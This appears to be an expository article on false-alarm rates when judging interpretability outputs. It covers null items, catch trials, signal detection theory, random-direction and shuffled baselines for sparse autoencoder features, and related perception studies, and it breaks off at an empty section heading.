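# Null items and catch trials for calibrating judges of interpretability outputs

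## What a null item measures

A null item is a decoy that researchers mix in with the outputs of an interpretability method. It has the same form as the other items but lacks the signal the judge is looking for. The share of null items that a judge accepts is its false positive rate, which researchers need to estimate how many of the judge's positive verdicts are correct.

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. As a language model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, whose meanings nobody chose in advance. Researchers therefore search the activations for features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, or a single unit of the network, that seems to stand for something, such as the current sentence being a question or the text being about pets. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so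 much of this work relies on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of 24,576 features for most layers of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. About 20 or fewer features in each of these dictionaries respond to any given input.

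The dictionary comes without labels, so a person or another language model, called the judge, has to assess whether a feature means anything.

### What the judge sees

The judge usually gets the feature's top-activating examples, which are the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. In a study by Kissane and colleagues, two authors sampled 30 features per SAE. For each feature, they looked through the top 20 examples, some weaker ones, and the words that the feature makes the model more likely to write next, then decided whether the feature's behavior had a clear explanation. For GPT-2 Small, they accepted 80 percent of the features, averaged over the layers.

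Raters also answer the question in other formats. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, let their raters answer yes, no or maybe. Crowdworkers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) wrote a description of the feature and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100. In *ADAPT* (2026), which compares ways of generating prompts that activate a feature, annotators read a proposed explanation and the highlighted top examples, then rate each prompt on a five-point scale that starts at "No discernible pattern". A rating on either scale becomes a yes-or-no verdict once someone sets the score above which an item counts as meaningful.

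In steering experiments, the judge sees a different kind of item. The researcher adds a vector to the model's activations while it writes, hoping to change the text in a particular way, such as making it more polite. The judge reads the result, often next to text from the unsteered model, and says whether it shows the intended change. A judge of model-written text can also do a matching task. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), three graduate students read a description of a feature and three sets of texts, and picked the set that fit the description.

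### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose that 40 of 100 features from one SAE carry the signal the judge is looking for. All 100 are real items only in the sense that the method under test produced them. The judge accepts 36 of the 40 and 18 of the other 60.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal present | 36 (hits) | 4 (misses) | 40 |
| Signal absent | 18 (false alarms) | 42 (correct rejections) | 60 |
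| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The judge accepts 36 of the 40 items with a signal, so the hit rate h is 0.90. It accepts 18 of the 60 items without a signal, so the false-alarm rate f is 0.30. The positive rate p is the share of all real items that the judge accepts, here 0.54. The true share θ is the share of real items that have a signal, here 0.40.

A researcher who has only the verdicts sees only the bottom row. She reports 54 meaningful features, but 18 of them, a third, are wrong, and she can't tell this from the total. A judge with the same hit rate and no false alarms would also accept 54 features if 60 carried a signal. A judge who accepts 54 percent of features regardless of their content would reach the same total on a dictionary with no signal.

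That third is easy to confuse with f, especially since the two numbers are close here. The third is 18 of the 54 accepted items, whereas f is 18 of the 60 items without a signal. If only 10 of the 100 features carried a signal, the same judge would accept 9 of them and 27 of the other 90. Three quarters of the positive verdicts would then be wrong, although f would still be 0.30.

An ordinary confidence interval does not account for raters' mistakes. Kissane and colleagues give an interval for each layer. In layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, where they accepted 80 percent of the features, it runs from 61 to 92 percent. That range reflects only the chance involved in drawing 30 features, although the paper says to expect rater mistakes in both directions.

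Null items let the researcher estimate f directly. She cannot tell which 60 features have no signal, but she can make items that she knows lack one and hide them among the rest. If the judge accepts 15 of 50 null items, f is about 0.30. If she also has an estimate of h, she can correct the count. The accuracy of the estimate of f depends on how closely the null items resemble the real items that have no signal.

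Nor is f a fixed trait of a person, like height. It moves with the judge's criterion, the amount of evidence the judge demands before saying yes. In signal detection theory, as Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, set it out, the evidence is noisy whether or not a signal is there, and the judge says yes when it passes the criterion. Two numbers then describe the judge:

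d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

The function z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the judge tells signal from noise. The position of the criterion, c, is negative for a judge who leans toward yes. The simple version of the theory assumes normal distributions of equal width for both kinds of item.

For the judge in the example, d′ is 1.81 and c is −0.38. If the same judge became stricter and moved to a neutral criterion, c = 0, with d′ unchanged, h would fall to about 0.82 and f to about 0.18. The judge would then accept about 44 of the same 100 features, ten fewer than before, although the dictionary is the same and the judge is no better at the task. Kissane and colleagues write that their raters had "a relatively high bar", which describes the raters' criterion and may well be true, but doesn't provide an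 estimate of f.

### Two things called catch trials

Researchers use the term "catch trial" to mean two different things, one of which is an attention check. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants saw images that strongly or weakly activate part of an image-recognition network, and chose which of two further images would also activate it strongly. In the catch trials, one of those two was a copy of an image already on the screen, so the right answer was obvious. The researchers used these trials to decide whether to discard a block of answers, for example because of fatigue.

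In *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation*, by contrast, a catch trial is a null item, a checkerboard without the gray circles that the participant has to detect. The *ISCEV and IPS guideline for the full-field stimulus test (FST)*, which covers a test of the faintest light a patient can see, includes both kinds of catch trial. It recommends "false positive" catch trials as an indication of how reliable the patient's answers are. It also mentions "false negative" catch trials, which use a light well above the patient's threshold, but advises caution because the light can disturb eyes that have adapted to the dark.

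A judge can pass every attention check and still have a high f. A conscientious judge might study all 20 examples and nearly always find something they have in common. This judge never misses an obvious answer but accepts most of the null items. Diligence may even raise f, since there is usually something to find in 20 sentences if one looks for long enough. A bored judge who clicks "no" throughout, by contrast, has a false-alarm rate of zero, and only the attention checks will catch him.

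A trial without a signal is still useful when the judge must choose between two images, even though a bias toward saying yes can't arise in that task. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a trial in which the images that barely activate a unit all suggest corn. A participant can rule out the corn picture and answer correctly without knowing what the unit does respond to. The control replaces the strongly activating images with ones that carry little or no information about the feature. If the task measures only understanding of the feature, people should then score 50 percent. Any excess is the equivalent of false alarms in a yes/no task.

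### Where signal-absent trials come from

Psychophysics, the experimental study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, has used such trials since the nineteenth century. To test the sense of touch, experimenters touched a person's skin with one or two compass points and asked how many the person felt. People sometimes feel two points when only one touches them. Researchers writing in German called this a *Vexirfehler*, roughly a "trick error", and some experimenters, following Gustav Fechner, deliberately included single touches in their series.

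In the 1890s study *Ueber die Trugwahrnehmung zweier Punkte bei der Berührung eines Punktes der Haut*, Henri and Tawney touched the forearms of two people with a single point 78 times each. The participants knew only that they might feel either one or two points. One reported two points 66 times and the other 64 times. When the experimenters mixed single and double touches, the same participants still reported two points on 46 of 76 and 29 of 38 single touches. Henri, a third participant, hardly ever made this error.

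Expectation had a large effect in another series, in which the experimenters showed the person either one or two points before each touch but always touched with one. Tawney felt two points in 39 of 49 trials after seeing two, and in 4 of 28 after seeing one. For the other participant the figures were 40 of 51 and 9 of 23. The samples are tiny and one of the two participants was an author, but f evidently differed from person to person and shifted with expectation. An annotator who reads a proposed explanation before looking at the examples, as in *ADAPT*, may be in the same position as someone who has just seen two points. Henri and Tawney also argued that the errors had partly physiological causes, because the illusory points lay in different directions depending on the spot touched. So a person who gave a false alarm may really have felt two points rather than guessed carelessly, much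 as a judge may really see a pattern in a null item.

Trials without a signal are now routine in much of this field. *The role of the AC component in human perception* tested whether people can feel electric fields, and used as many sham trials as real ones. But researchers sometimes leave such trials out. They had long measured inattentional blindness, the failure to notice an unexpected object while busy with something else, by asking people whether they noticed anything unusual. Nartker and colleagues added trials in which nothing unusual appeared, for the first time as far as they know. In one experiment, 7.2 percent of people shown no extra object said yes, compared with 71 percent of those shown one. These rates give a criterion of c = 0.45, a bias toward answering no, so counting only the yes answers understated what people had seen. Judges of network features can err the other way,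 and they do report patterns in null items.

### Why agreement and blinding are not enough

Researchers who worry about their judges often add a second one and report how well the two agree. But the judges' errors aren't independent, because both look at the same examples. If ten sentences happen to share a topic, both will notice. If the errors were independent, with h = 0.90 and f = 0.30 for each judge, both would accept about 32 of the 40 features with a signal and only about 5 of the other 60. The share of jointly accepted features that are wrong would then drop from a third to about one in seven. In the worst case, both judges accept exactly the same features, including the same 18 without a signal, so they agree perfectly and a third of the findings are still wrong.

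In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed annotators sets of sentences without telling them whether each set came from a unit of the network, a random direction or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern for most of the random directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the related point that an automated score can be reliable, and can separate one variant of a method from another, without being a valid test of whether the method has recovered the network's features.

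Agreement on what a pattern is provides better evidence than agreement that one exists, because two people who each imagine a pattern will often imagine different ones. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) had four people and two AI models describe sets of four generated images without knowing which method had made them, then measured how similar the descriptions were. However, judges will still give much the same description to four images that share a trait by accident.

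Hiding the method, as that study did, addresses a different problem, which is that judges may favor their own method. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed judges features from a new type of SAE and from a standard one in random order, with the source hidden. Counting no as 0, maybe as 1 and yes as 2, they found a difference of 0.13 in favor of the new type, with a 90 percent interval from 0 to 0.26. Blinding makes that comparison fairer, but it doesn't correct the level of either score, because a judge who says yes too readily will do so for both types. The size of the difference can also still be wrong. The judge from the example accepts 54 features from a dictionary where 40 carry a signal, and 66 from one where 60 do, so a true gap of 20 appears as 12.

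The crowdworkers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* gave randomly sampled SAE features an average score of 52.8 out of 100 and randomly sampled neurons 32.6. The sampling was random, but every item was a real feature or neuron rather than a random direction. The SAE features clearly scored higher, but judging how good 52.8 is requires knowing what the same crowdworkers would have given a direction with no meaning, which could be 5 or 45.

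## How often judges find meaning in null items

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured the kind of baseline that the crowdworkers' ratings lack. They used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to turn each of 624,712 sentences into a list of 768 numbers. The sentences came from four sources: questions from the website Quora, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For a neuron, meaning one position in the list, they took the ten sentences from one source with the highest numbers in that position. For a random direction, they ranked the sentences by a random weighted sum of all 768 numbers and took the top ten. They also made sets of ten sentences picked at random.

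Two of the researchers annotated each set. They knew which source its sentences came from but not which type of set it was. Any property shared by at least three of the ten sentences counted as a pattern, even one as plain as similar length.

| Item | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Positive rate of a single annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 | 3 | 84% |
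| Random directions | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 | 0 | 91% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 | 14 | 33% |

The last column is calculated from the others. For random sentences, 29 sets with two verdicts each make 58 verdicts, of which 4 × 2 + 11 = 19 were positive. A study with one rater per feature needs this single-annotator rate, because it has no second verdict to check the first against.

### Two questions, two false-alarm rates

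Whether f is 0.33 or 0.91 depends on the question the judge is answering. If the question is whether ten sentences have something in common, the random sentences are the null items and f is 0.33, well below the 0.84 for neurons. If the question is whether a direction stands for something BERT has learned, the random directions are the null items and f is 0.91. That is slightly above the rate for neurons, though with so few sets the difference could easily be chance. The annotators' verdicts were therefore informative about the sentences but useless for telling a neuron from a random direction. Most of the patterns they found in random directions were real, because sentences at the far end of a random direction often do resemble each other.

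Some of BERT's directions may be meaningful even if f is high. Bolukbasi and colleagues split the sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. In any single source, this happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected if the five groups were ordered at random. It happened in all four sources for 1.9 percent of pairs, far more often than expected by chance. So there was some signal, but the annotators' yes-or-no verdicts couldn't show where it was.

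A rate of 33 percent for random sentences is unsurprising, because a property needs to appear in only three of ten sentences. If one sentence in ten has some property, such as mentioning a war, the chance that at least three of ten random sentences have it is about 7 percent. With five or six such properties, all independent, the chance that at least one appears in three or more sentences is 30 to 35 percent. An annotator who can name any property has many more than six to choose from.

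Verdicts also varied with the source of the sentences. On random sets, 0 of 10 individual verdicts were positive for Quora questions, 15 of 36 for the two Wikipedia collections, and 4 of 12 for the novels. These samples are small, and even the overall rate of 4 sets in 29 has a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 32 percent. Still, the difference fits the researchers' view that the sources have built-in topic biases. For example, three of ten random Wikipedia sentences may well be about geography. An annotator who notices this is right about the sentences, and the verdict counts as a false alarm only because nothing in the network selected them for that topic.

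Patterns in random sets of sentences were also weaker. When annotators found one, it covered 5.1 of the ten sentences on average, compared with 6.8 for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. A stricter rule, such as requiring a pattern to cover seven of the ten sentences, would therefore remove more of the patterns in random sets than in the other two groups. It would do little to distinguish random directions from neurons, because their patterns were equally strong.

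### What a second annotator adds

Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that the annotators disagreed on 38 percent of the random sentence sets, but only 18 percent of the random directions and 8 percent of the neurons. They take this as a sign that the patterns in top-activating sentences are more real. Part of the difference follows from the positive rates alone. Two judges who each accept 91 percent of items regardless of content will disagree on about 5 items in 33, because they rarely reject an item. The annotators disagreed on 6 of the 33 random directions.

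The same calculation for random sentences, with a positive rate of 33 percent, predicts about 13 disagreements in 29 sets, and there were 11. On the null items, the annotators therefore agreed little or no more often than chance would predict from their positive rates. They agreed clearly more often than chance only for neurons, with 2 disagreements where chance would give about 7.

A second judge is therefore quite useful for random sentences. Requiring two positive verdicts lowered f for these items from 33 to 14 percent, close to the 11 percent expected if the judges' errors were fully independent and far from the 33 percent expected if they made exactly the same mistakes. For random directions, the same rule lowered f only from 91 to 82 percent, because when f is that high, the second judge rarely rejects an item that the first accepted.

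The six annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, finding from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction. These figures aren't false-alarm rates, since one direction can have several patterns and the figures don't separate neurons from null items. They also don't quite match the main results, because the annotators' totals add up to 204 annotations, whereas two annotators for each of 87 sets would make 174. But a nearly threefold difference among colleagues doing the same task is a good reason to estimate f for each judge separately.

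### Three explanations of the illusion

Bolukbasi and colleagues describe an "illusion" in which a neuron can show a clear pattern in one source and a quite different one in another. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences in one of the Wikipedia collections began with a date and reported an event, while those in the novels described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Someone who had seen only the Quora questions would have reported, probably with some confidence, that the neuron responds to song meanings. On average, the annotated neurons had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

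The researchers offer three explanations. The first is that each source covers only a narrow slice of the sentences people could write, and BERT places each slice in its own region of activation space. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's source with high accuracy from BERT's activations alone. The sentences at the far end of a direction therefore differ in kind from one source to another. This explains why the pattern changes between sources, but not why there is a pattern at all.

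The researchers suggest an explanation they call local semantic coherence, meaning that BERT puts similar sentences close together, so ten sentences from the far end of any direction may come from the same neighborhood and share a topic. To test this, they compared how similar the top ten sentences were to each other with how similar each was to its nearest neighbors in the full space. The two sets of similarities overlapped more where annotators had found a pattern (a score of 0.026) than where they had not (0.010, p = 0.0004). Within single sources, the difference was clear for Quora and the novels but less certain for the two Wikipedia collections (p = 0.090 and 0.064).

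The illusion persisted when the researchers left out the 1 percent of Quora questions that lie farthest from the rest, and even when they left out the farthest 10 percent, so a few odd sentences do not fully explain it. The farthest 1 percent did account for 48 percent of all top activations, and several neurons responded most strongly to questions with nested quotation marks.

Their last explanation is that annotators make errors, seeing patterns where there may be none. They cite the split verdicts and the differences between annotators as evidence. The random sentences give a rough idea of how much this can explain. Those sentences were chosen without using a direction or a neighborhood, so their 33 percent rate comes from imagination and accidental overlap in topic. Those two causes alone would not raise the rate to 84 or 91 percent.

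### Correct answers without the evidence

Judges who choose between two images can sometimes find the right one by elimination. The control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* measured how much this raises scores for two image-recognition networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. The researchers ranked 50,000 images by how much they activate a unit and replaced the strongly activating examples with images from around rank 25,000.

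Each participant did 40 trials, and chance was 50 percent. For ResNet-50, 62 people scored 60.0 percent over 2,480 trials (95 percent interval 58.1 to 62.0). For ViT-B/32, 46 people scored 53.6 percent over 1,840 trials (51.3 to 55.9). The intervals treat all trials as independent, but one person's answers probably resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. This hardly matters for ResNet-50, but it would bring the lower end of the ViT-B/32 interval closer to chance.

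Under a simple model in which participants either know the answer or guess between two images, a score of 60 percent means they knew it in 20 percent of trials, because guessing gets them half of the other 80 percent right. A score of 53.6 percent means they knew it in about 7 percent.

They knew mainly what the unit does not respond to, because the barely activating images stayed on the screen. Ruling out a choice on that basis is sound reasoning from real evidence. Imagined patterns barely affect such a score. Someone who sees a theme in the mid-ranked images and picks the new image that fits it will be right about half the time, because a theme unrelated to the unit can't indicate the correct answer. The excess over 50 percent therefore mainly measures elimination, and someone convinced by a meaningless set of images scores about the same as someone who admits to guessing.

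The excess over baseline still matters because it differs between networks. An earlier study reported 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for ViT-B/32, but ViT-B/32 has the larger excess when each is measured from its own baseline.

Because of this problem, the researchers dropped the two-choice format for their main study, which compared SAE features from six vision models. For each feature, participants saw one computer-generated image and nine natural images that strongly activate it, along with heatmaps of where in those images it responds. Some then clicked on the spot in a new image where they expected the feature to respond. Others described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Of about 440 recruits, 377 qualified for inclusion by getting at least four of six practice trials right, passing all four attention checks, and finishing in a normal time. They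 gave about 13,400 responses.

Neither task showed participants a null feature as a baseline. The researchers calculated chance levels instead, and both calculations miss something that null items could measure. In the clicking task, a score of 0.5 means a click on a spot where the feature's activation equals the average for that image. Random clicks don't necessarily average 0.5. If 70 percent of the image lies below the average, which can happen when a feature responds strongly in one small area, their expected score is 0.40. People also don't click at random. They may click on the main object out of habit, and if features tend to respond to main objects, they will score above 0.5 without understanding the feature.

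Another AI model scored the descriptions by measuring how well each sentence matched parts of the nine images. The median scores of the six vision models ranged from 0.253 to 0.274, compared with a baseline of 0.19, the average match between descriptions and images that belong to different features. Mismatched pairs need no new participants, but they measure how well a description fits images that its writer never saw. Someone looking at nine images with no common cause might write "objects against a plain background", which could fit those images very well.

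Participants' confidence would not have exposed such cases. Participants were most confident about features from the model DINOv2, with an average of 3.68, but these features had the lowest scores both for clicking and for agreement between different people's descriptions.

### Faces in pure noise

Perception researchers have studied false alarms for their own sake, often with images of pure noise. Seeing a familiar thing such as a face in a random pattern is called pareidolia. Noise images are cleaner null items than random sentences because whoever generates the noise knows that it contains no face. Experiments differ in what participants expect to see and in what counts as seeing it.

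In *Overly Strong Priors for Socially Meaningful Visual Signals*, participants looked at 100 noisy images for three seconds each and said after each one whether it showed a face. Sixty of the images were pure noise. The researchers told participants only that some images would contain a human face, so participants had to form their own idea of how many. They used each person's answers to estimate how strongly that person was inclined to detect a face before looking. People who judge network features usually start from a similar position, because they know that some features are meaningful but not what share.

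*No common factor for illusory percepts* isolates the effect of expectation by having participants search the same pure-noise images for faces in one task and for letters in another. If they report more faces than letters, the images cannot be the reason. An equivalent test for features would show judges the same null set twice, suggesting once that it might be about a topic and once that it might be about grammar.

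Practice can have a similar effect. *Illusory face detection in pure noise images* deliberately induced false alarms in order to record brain activity while people saw faces that weren't there. Before the test, its nine participants went through training intended to make them more likely to detect faces in noise. Training raters on a series of very clear features may unintentionally make them more likely to find meaning in null items.

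The wording of the question also matters. *Structural MRI study of Pareidolia and Visual Hallucinations in Drug–Naïve Parkinson’s disease* describes a clinical version of the test with 40 noise images, 8 of which contain a face. Participants had up to a minute for each image and got no feedback. When someone said that an image looked like a face, the examiner asked whether they saw an actual face or something that resembled one, and counted the response only if they said they saw an actual face. Raters of features rarely get such a follow-up question, although "this feature responds to travel" is a much stronger claim than "these sentences all have something to do with travel".

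Rare false alarms also add up quickly under this clinical test's scoring rule. One illusory face in any of the 32 images without a face is enough for a finding of pareidolia. If a person has a false-alarm rate of 2 percent per image and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 32 images is 48 percent. The same applies to a researcher who searches 32 meaningless features for one good example to put in a paper.

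False alarms in noise aren't spread evenly over the images, either. In *Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception*, observers looked for faces in images that contained only noise. Analysis of their choices showed that they saw a face when the noise contained a simple arrangement resembling eyes, nose and mouth. Only some noise images will contain such an arrangement by chance, so different people will tend to go wrong on the same ones. An estimate of f from a handful of null items can therefore be far off, however many judges see them.

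These results don't give a value of f that researchers could apply to network features. The participants knew in advance what they were looking for, whereas a judge of features can accept any pattern, which should raise f. But people are unusually quick to see faces and probably less quick to see a shared grammatical construction, which should lower it.

### Ratings of SAE features without null items

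Studies in which people rate SAE features have mostly controlled for other sources of error. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, five raters judged 150 features from one language model and seven raters judged 192 from another. The raters were blinded to the SAE type, layer and part of the network, except that a technical problem forced them to judge one group separately. Each rater saw features of both SAE types from the same places in the network, so the researchers could compare the two types within each rater. The one-sided test for an advantage of the new type gave p = 0.060 overall, and 0.15 and 0.13 for the two models separately. The researchers concluded that the new type's features were at least comparable.

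The procedure they describe has no null items. Adding them would have been easy, since the procedure already matched two features for each rater and each place in the network. One random direction per pair would have added 171 verdicts to the existing 342. The researchers could then have reported how far each type of SAE scored above random directions, as well as how the two types compared.

Kissane and colleagues expected false positives in which a rater settles on one interpretation of a feature that responds to several unrelated things, but they did not measure how often this happened. Their two raters inspected the features together, so there is no record of how often the two would have disagreed. Null items do not detect this kind of error, because a feature with several meanings is not the same as a random direction. A judge could reject every null item and still describe only one of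 a feature's three meanings.

Their results still put an upper limit on f. The positive rate is an average of h and f, weighted by the true share, so it can't be lower than f as long as a judge accepts items with a signal at least as often as items without one. In GPT-2 Small, the share of features that the raters accepted ranged from 97 percent in three of the layers down to 60 percent in layer 8. If the raters applied the same criterion throughout, their f was at most about 0.60, or 0.77 at the upper end of the 95 percent interval for that layer.

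So the 91 percent that annotators in the BERT study reached on random directions cannot apply to these raters, probably because the criteria differed. Kissane and colleagues looked for a clear pattern in all 20 top examples, as well as in weaker ones, whereas three sentences in ten were enough for a pattern in the BERT study. Even so, f could be anywhere from zero to well over a half. An 80 percent average could therefore mean that most of the features carry a signal, if f is near zero, or that perhaps only half of them do, if f is 0.60.

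For a few features, the researchers went beyond a rating. One feature seemed to respond when the word "board" was about to recur after an earlier appearance in the text. They wrote a simple rule for when the feature should activate and compared it with the feature's behavior over a million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. The feature's strong activations matched the rule closely. They found 68 places where the rule applied but the feature did not activate, and checked each by hand. An imagined pattern would probably fail such a test, but the test would be impractical in most studies for every feature in a random sample.

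Crowdworkers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* rated features chosen for their influence on the model's grammar as more interpretable than randomly sampled features. But the randomly sampled features are learned features too, so they are no substitute for null items.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews SAE controls that do remove the learned signal, but these are scored by automated procedures, not people. In one, researchers froze part of an SAE at its random starting values and trained only the rest. A language model then tried to predict from written descriptions when each feature would be active. The partly frozen SAEs scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. People looking at the same features might have separated the two kinds much better or no better.

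## Choosing null items for features

A researcher adding null items to a rating study of SAE features must first decide what the items should lack. This decision changed f almost threefold in the BERT study. The right choice depends on what she wants to claim, which may be that a feature's top-activating examples have something in common, that the feature's direction picks out common content better than other directions do, or that the network learned the feature in training. The null items must lack the claimed property and otherwise resemble the real items as closely as possible.

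The table lists the main candidates from weakest to strongest. A stronger null item keeps more of a real item's properties, so outperforming it supports a more specific claim.

| Null item | What it keeps | What it destroys | What a positive verdict on it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random set of inputs | Topics and style of the dataset | Any link to the network | The judge erred or noticed a regularity of the dataset |
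| Shuffled activations | Firing rate, strengths, highlighting | The link between activation and content | The same, or the highlighting swayed the judge |
| Random direction in the trained network | The network's grouping of similar inputs | Whatever sets learned directions apart | The pattern may be real, but many directions have one |
| SAE with random parts | Dictionary size and whatever the other parts learned | Learning in the random parts | The pattern doesn't require learning in those parts |
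| SAE trained on an untrained network | Statistics of the text, architecture, SAE training | Everything the network learned | The pattern doesn't require a trained network |

### Random inputs

The simplest null item is a random set of texts from the corpus that supplied the real examples. Because the network didn't influence which texts were chosen, any pattern a judge reports is either the judge's error or a regularity of the dataset. A researcher can often tell which by asking judges to write down the pattern and then counting how many new random texts share it. For example, "product reviews" is a correct description if 40 percent of the corpus consists of product reviews, but a judge who writes "things coming to an end" about texts on a bridge, a marriage and a soup recipe has probably imagined the pattern.

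Real features easily beat a null item made of random texts, because their examples only have to be more alike than the random texts are. The BERT study suggests that the examples for almost any direction would pass this test. Random texts also come without activations, so there is nothing to highlight, and a judge who has seen a few items will quickly recognize the null ones.

### Shuffled activations

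Shuffling a real feature's activations solves the highlighting problem. The researcher takes the feature's activation at every token in the corpus, reassigns these values to tokens at random, and picks the top examples again. The null item then has the same firing rate (the share of tokens on which the feature is active) and the same range of activation strengths as the real feature, but its activations are no longer linked to the content of the text.

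A milder version keeps the real texts but moves the highlights to other tokens in each one. If "deduct" was highlighted in ten texts about tax law, the judge now sees the same texts with words like "the" and "early" highlighted. This is a null item if the claim is that the feature responds to a particular word, so a judge who accepts it has mistakenly gone by the topic and ignored the highlights. It is not a null item if the claim is that the feature responds to tax law, because the texts still fit that claim.

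A researcher can also shuffle across features by randomly permuting each token's activation values among the features. Every token keeps its number of active features, so tokens that activate many features still turn up more often than others. But each shuffled feature now mixes activations from many real ones. If the judge is rating written descriptions, it is simpler to pair each description with another feature's examples.

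Some shuffles don't change anything the judge sees. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, a standard suite of automated tests for SAEs, and included a control SAE with a shuffled decoder. The decoder holds the direction each feature adds when the SAE rebuilds the activations. After the shuffle, each feature still responds to the same inputs but adds a direction that belongs to another feature. Its top-activating examples don't change, so it can't serve as a null item for a judge who sees only those. It could serve for raters who also look at which words a feature makes more likely, as Kissane and colleagues' raters did.

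### Random directions

To make a random direction, the researcher draws one number from a normal distribution for each dimension of the activations and scales the vector to length one. She then takes its dot product with the activations at every token and uses the tokens with the highest results for the top-activating examples.

The trained network still places similar inputs close together, so the examples often share a real topic, as they did in the BERT study. But the shared topic isn't evidence that the direction is special, because many other directions would produce patterns just as clear.

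Random directions can look meaningful even though, in a large space, they almost never coincide with real features. Activations in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, have 2,304 dimensions. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. Even among 73,728 features pointing in random directions, the closest to a given random direction would usually have a similarity of only about 0.09. Such a slight overlap may still be enough to produce a pattern, because if a feature is extremely strong on a few inputs, those inputs can fill the top ten for any direction that overlaps with it a little.

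How the researcher draws the direction also matters, because activations vary far more along some directions than along others. She can treat all directions equally, or measure how the activations vary and favor the directions in which they vary most. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tried both in SAEs with random parts. With random decoder directions, the SAE reproduced 57 percent of the variation in the activations if the directions followed the spread of the data, and 43 percent if they didn't. That suggests that the data-based directions are harder null items. But with random encoder vectors, the SAE reproduced only 11 percent if the vectors followed the data, and 48 percent if they didn't. A careful study would include both kinds of direction and report f for each.

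### SAEs with random parts

The other part of an SAE, the encoder, determines how strongly each feature responds to an input. Korznikov and colleagues built the partly frozen SAEs mentioned earlier, in which either the encoder or the decoder stayed random. In a third version, with a "soft-frozen" decoder, the directions could move, but their cosine similarity to their starting points had to stay at least 0.8.

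Only the frozen encoder provides null items for judging top-activating examples. Each of its features responds along a random direction, and training can adjust little more than the threshold. If the decoder is frozen instead, the encoder can still learn when each feature should respond, so the examples may show a learned pattern.

The automated scores fit this. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, described 200 features per SAE and was tested on 100 texts for each feature, half of which activated it. The SAE with the soft-frozen decoder averaged 0.88, and the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. The partly random SAEs that nearly matched the fully trained one were therefore those with trained encoders.

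A soft-frozen decoder is also not very random. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so each can turn by up to about 37 degrees. That is enough for a direction that starts at right angles to a feature to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, about thirty times what is typical by chance. Partial matches of this kind are possible even though, as Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate, the decoder has practically no chance of matching an arbitrary feature exactly.

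They also compared the SAEs on three other measures. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing accuracy is how well the single best feature identifies a property such as a text's language or sentiment, where chance is 0.5. The editing score measures whether exchanging feature values changes one fact without changing others. For example, a successful edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The table gives the results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs.

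| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper's summary reports that the random baselines match trained SAEs in probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures come from different rows of the table, and no single baseline matched the trained SAEs on every metric. The researchers made 30 comparisons between a baseline and a fully trained SAE, using two types of SAE, two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of the larger Llama-3-8B. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. With three runs per SAE, a difference that isn't significant may still be real.

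Explained variance separated trained from random SAEs best, but it is a poor guide to whether an SAE learned the right features. In a test on artificial activations with known true features, three of four SAE types explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features.

The interpretability scores of 0.88 and 0.90 may be too close to tell apart. Chanin ran a similar automated test five times on one SAE for the same layer of the same model, and found that scores from two single runs must differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues ran their test once. They advise anyone who proposes a new type of SAE to train all three baselines on the same data and read the gap on each measure separately, which seems wise given how much the gaps vary.

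### Untrained SAEs on trained networks

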